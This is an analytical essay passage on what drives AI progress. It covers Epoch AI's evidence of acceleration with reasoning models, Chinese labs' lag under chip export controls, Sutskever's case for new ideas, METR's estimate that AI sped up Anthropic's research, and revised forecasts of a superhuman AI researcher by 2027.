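A later and more careful analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks with no outside tools and only five attempts, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little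 to reveal a change in pace.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that progress has run at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Scores also jumped by nearly 5 points when reasoning models appeared, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The higher rate had lasted almost two years by the end of that period, so progress accelerated in addition to the initial jump. The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work, because the three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics.

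The method seems to have come after the other factors. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, because training compute had been growing fivefold a year since 2020 and growth in chip sales had slowed by 2024.

But the method depended on earlier spending. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models did better on some problems when they wrote out their steps. Researchers probably still lacked a model good enough to learn this way. Reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reinforce, and a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts produces plenty of them, while one that solves it once in a million produces almost none. Companies had made models good enough by paying for larger training runs.

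Funding may also have contributed in another way, because at around the same time companies began spending more on reinforcement learning and letting models do more computing for each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the switch to reasoning was worth about as much as using ten times more compute in the main phase of training, though the resulting models cost much more to run.

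### Chinese companies with fewer chips

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. This is close to a natural experiment, because Chinese companies can read the same research as American ones and some have plenty of money, but they can't freely buy the best chips.

Epoch AI's scores show how far Chinese models have been behind American ones. For each Chinese model, the table lists the first model from an American company that scored at least as well.

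| Chinese model | Score | First American model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year, slightly less than the leading models' 14. Most of these scores are uncertain by plus or minus two or three points, or about two months of progress, so the exact delays are unreliable. But if the number of chips had determined the rate of progress, one would expect the gap to have kept widening, and it didn't.

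This is good evidence that a company can stay close behind the leaders with less computing power, but weaker evidence that it can lead. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, other companies knew what to aim for and could learn from published research and the output of rivals' models. No Chinese model set a new record on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and August 2026. If a company with few chips set a record using its own method, the case that ideas matter more than computing power would be much stronger.

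The restrictions also have gaps. Chinese companies could use chips they had bought earlier, weaker chips that the rules allowed, and computers in other countries. We can't tell how much progress these companies made per chip without knowing how much computing each model used.

### Sutskever's case for new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three builders of AlexNet, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that ideas were again the main constraint. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies saw scaling as a safe investment because more data and computing reliably gave a better model. But the supply of text is limited, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do.

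His main reason was that models learn much less efficiently than people. They need far more examples to learn a skill, and they still make basic mistakes even though they do well on difficult tests. He thought fixing this would take new research, which would not necessarily require the largest computers. For example, no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors. He also said there were now more companies than ideas.

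Gundlach's results support part of this argument. Most of the gain they could account for came from one new design, while many small refinements added little, which suggests that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs. But the results are also evidence against being able to find such designs with little computing power. If an idea helps only at large scale, a researcher with 64 chips may test it and discard it. Sutskever also has an obvious reason to think that ideas matter more, because he runs Safe Superintelligence, a company with far less computing power than OpenAI.

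Progress on tests did not slow after the interview. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. Sutskever could fairly answer that he distrusts high test scores. Another reply is that the choice between scale and new designs leaves out data. In September 2026, Patel and J. Han argued that progress in the main phase of training was mostly coming from data.

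### AI models as researchers

If ideas are the constraint, AI that helps find them could speed up progress without a larger training budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for this effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

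Steady growth in training compute can still drive much of AI progress without contributing to the change in its speed.

Human researchers still ran the work and mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. They had answered with little thought, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, since experiments still take time to run.

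METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

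By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration in Google DeepMind's AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, which is a funding explanation.

Google's leaders sounded more excited. That same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as therandomarchivist's newsletter *2027* reports. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called RSI a major factor in the company's recent gains.

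These statements can be consistent with the October report. Suppose that new ideas are getting harder to find, so that people working without AI would have made 20% less progress this year than last. If AI made up the difference, progress would continue at the old rate and AI would still be a major factor. But Kavukcuoglu's remark came without a measurement, so it is weaker evidence than the report. Anthropic may also have gotten more out of AI than Google did, or METR may have seen a change that didn't yet appear in Google's data, since METR's figures included models that Anthropic had not released.

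AI assistance counts as both readiness and funding. It is a tool that researchers lacked a few years ago, which makes it a form of readiness. But a company can also pay for more chips to run more copies of a model, which is much like hiring more staff. Yudkowsky objects that large research teams work badly together, and until recently this limited what such spending could achieve. It is still unclear whether the same objection applies to thousands of copies of a model.

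The "AI 2027" forecasters changed their predictions after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of one doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

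All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. They based this forecast on several estimates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

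These forecasts are less independent than they look, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph. If forecasters had started from Google's finding of no significant acceleration, the same methods would have given later dates.
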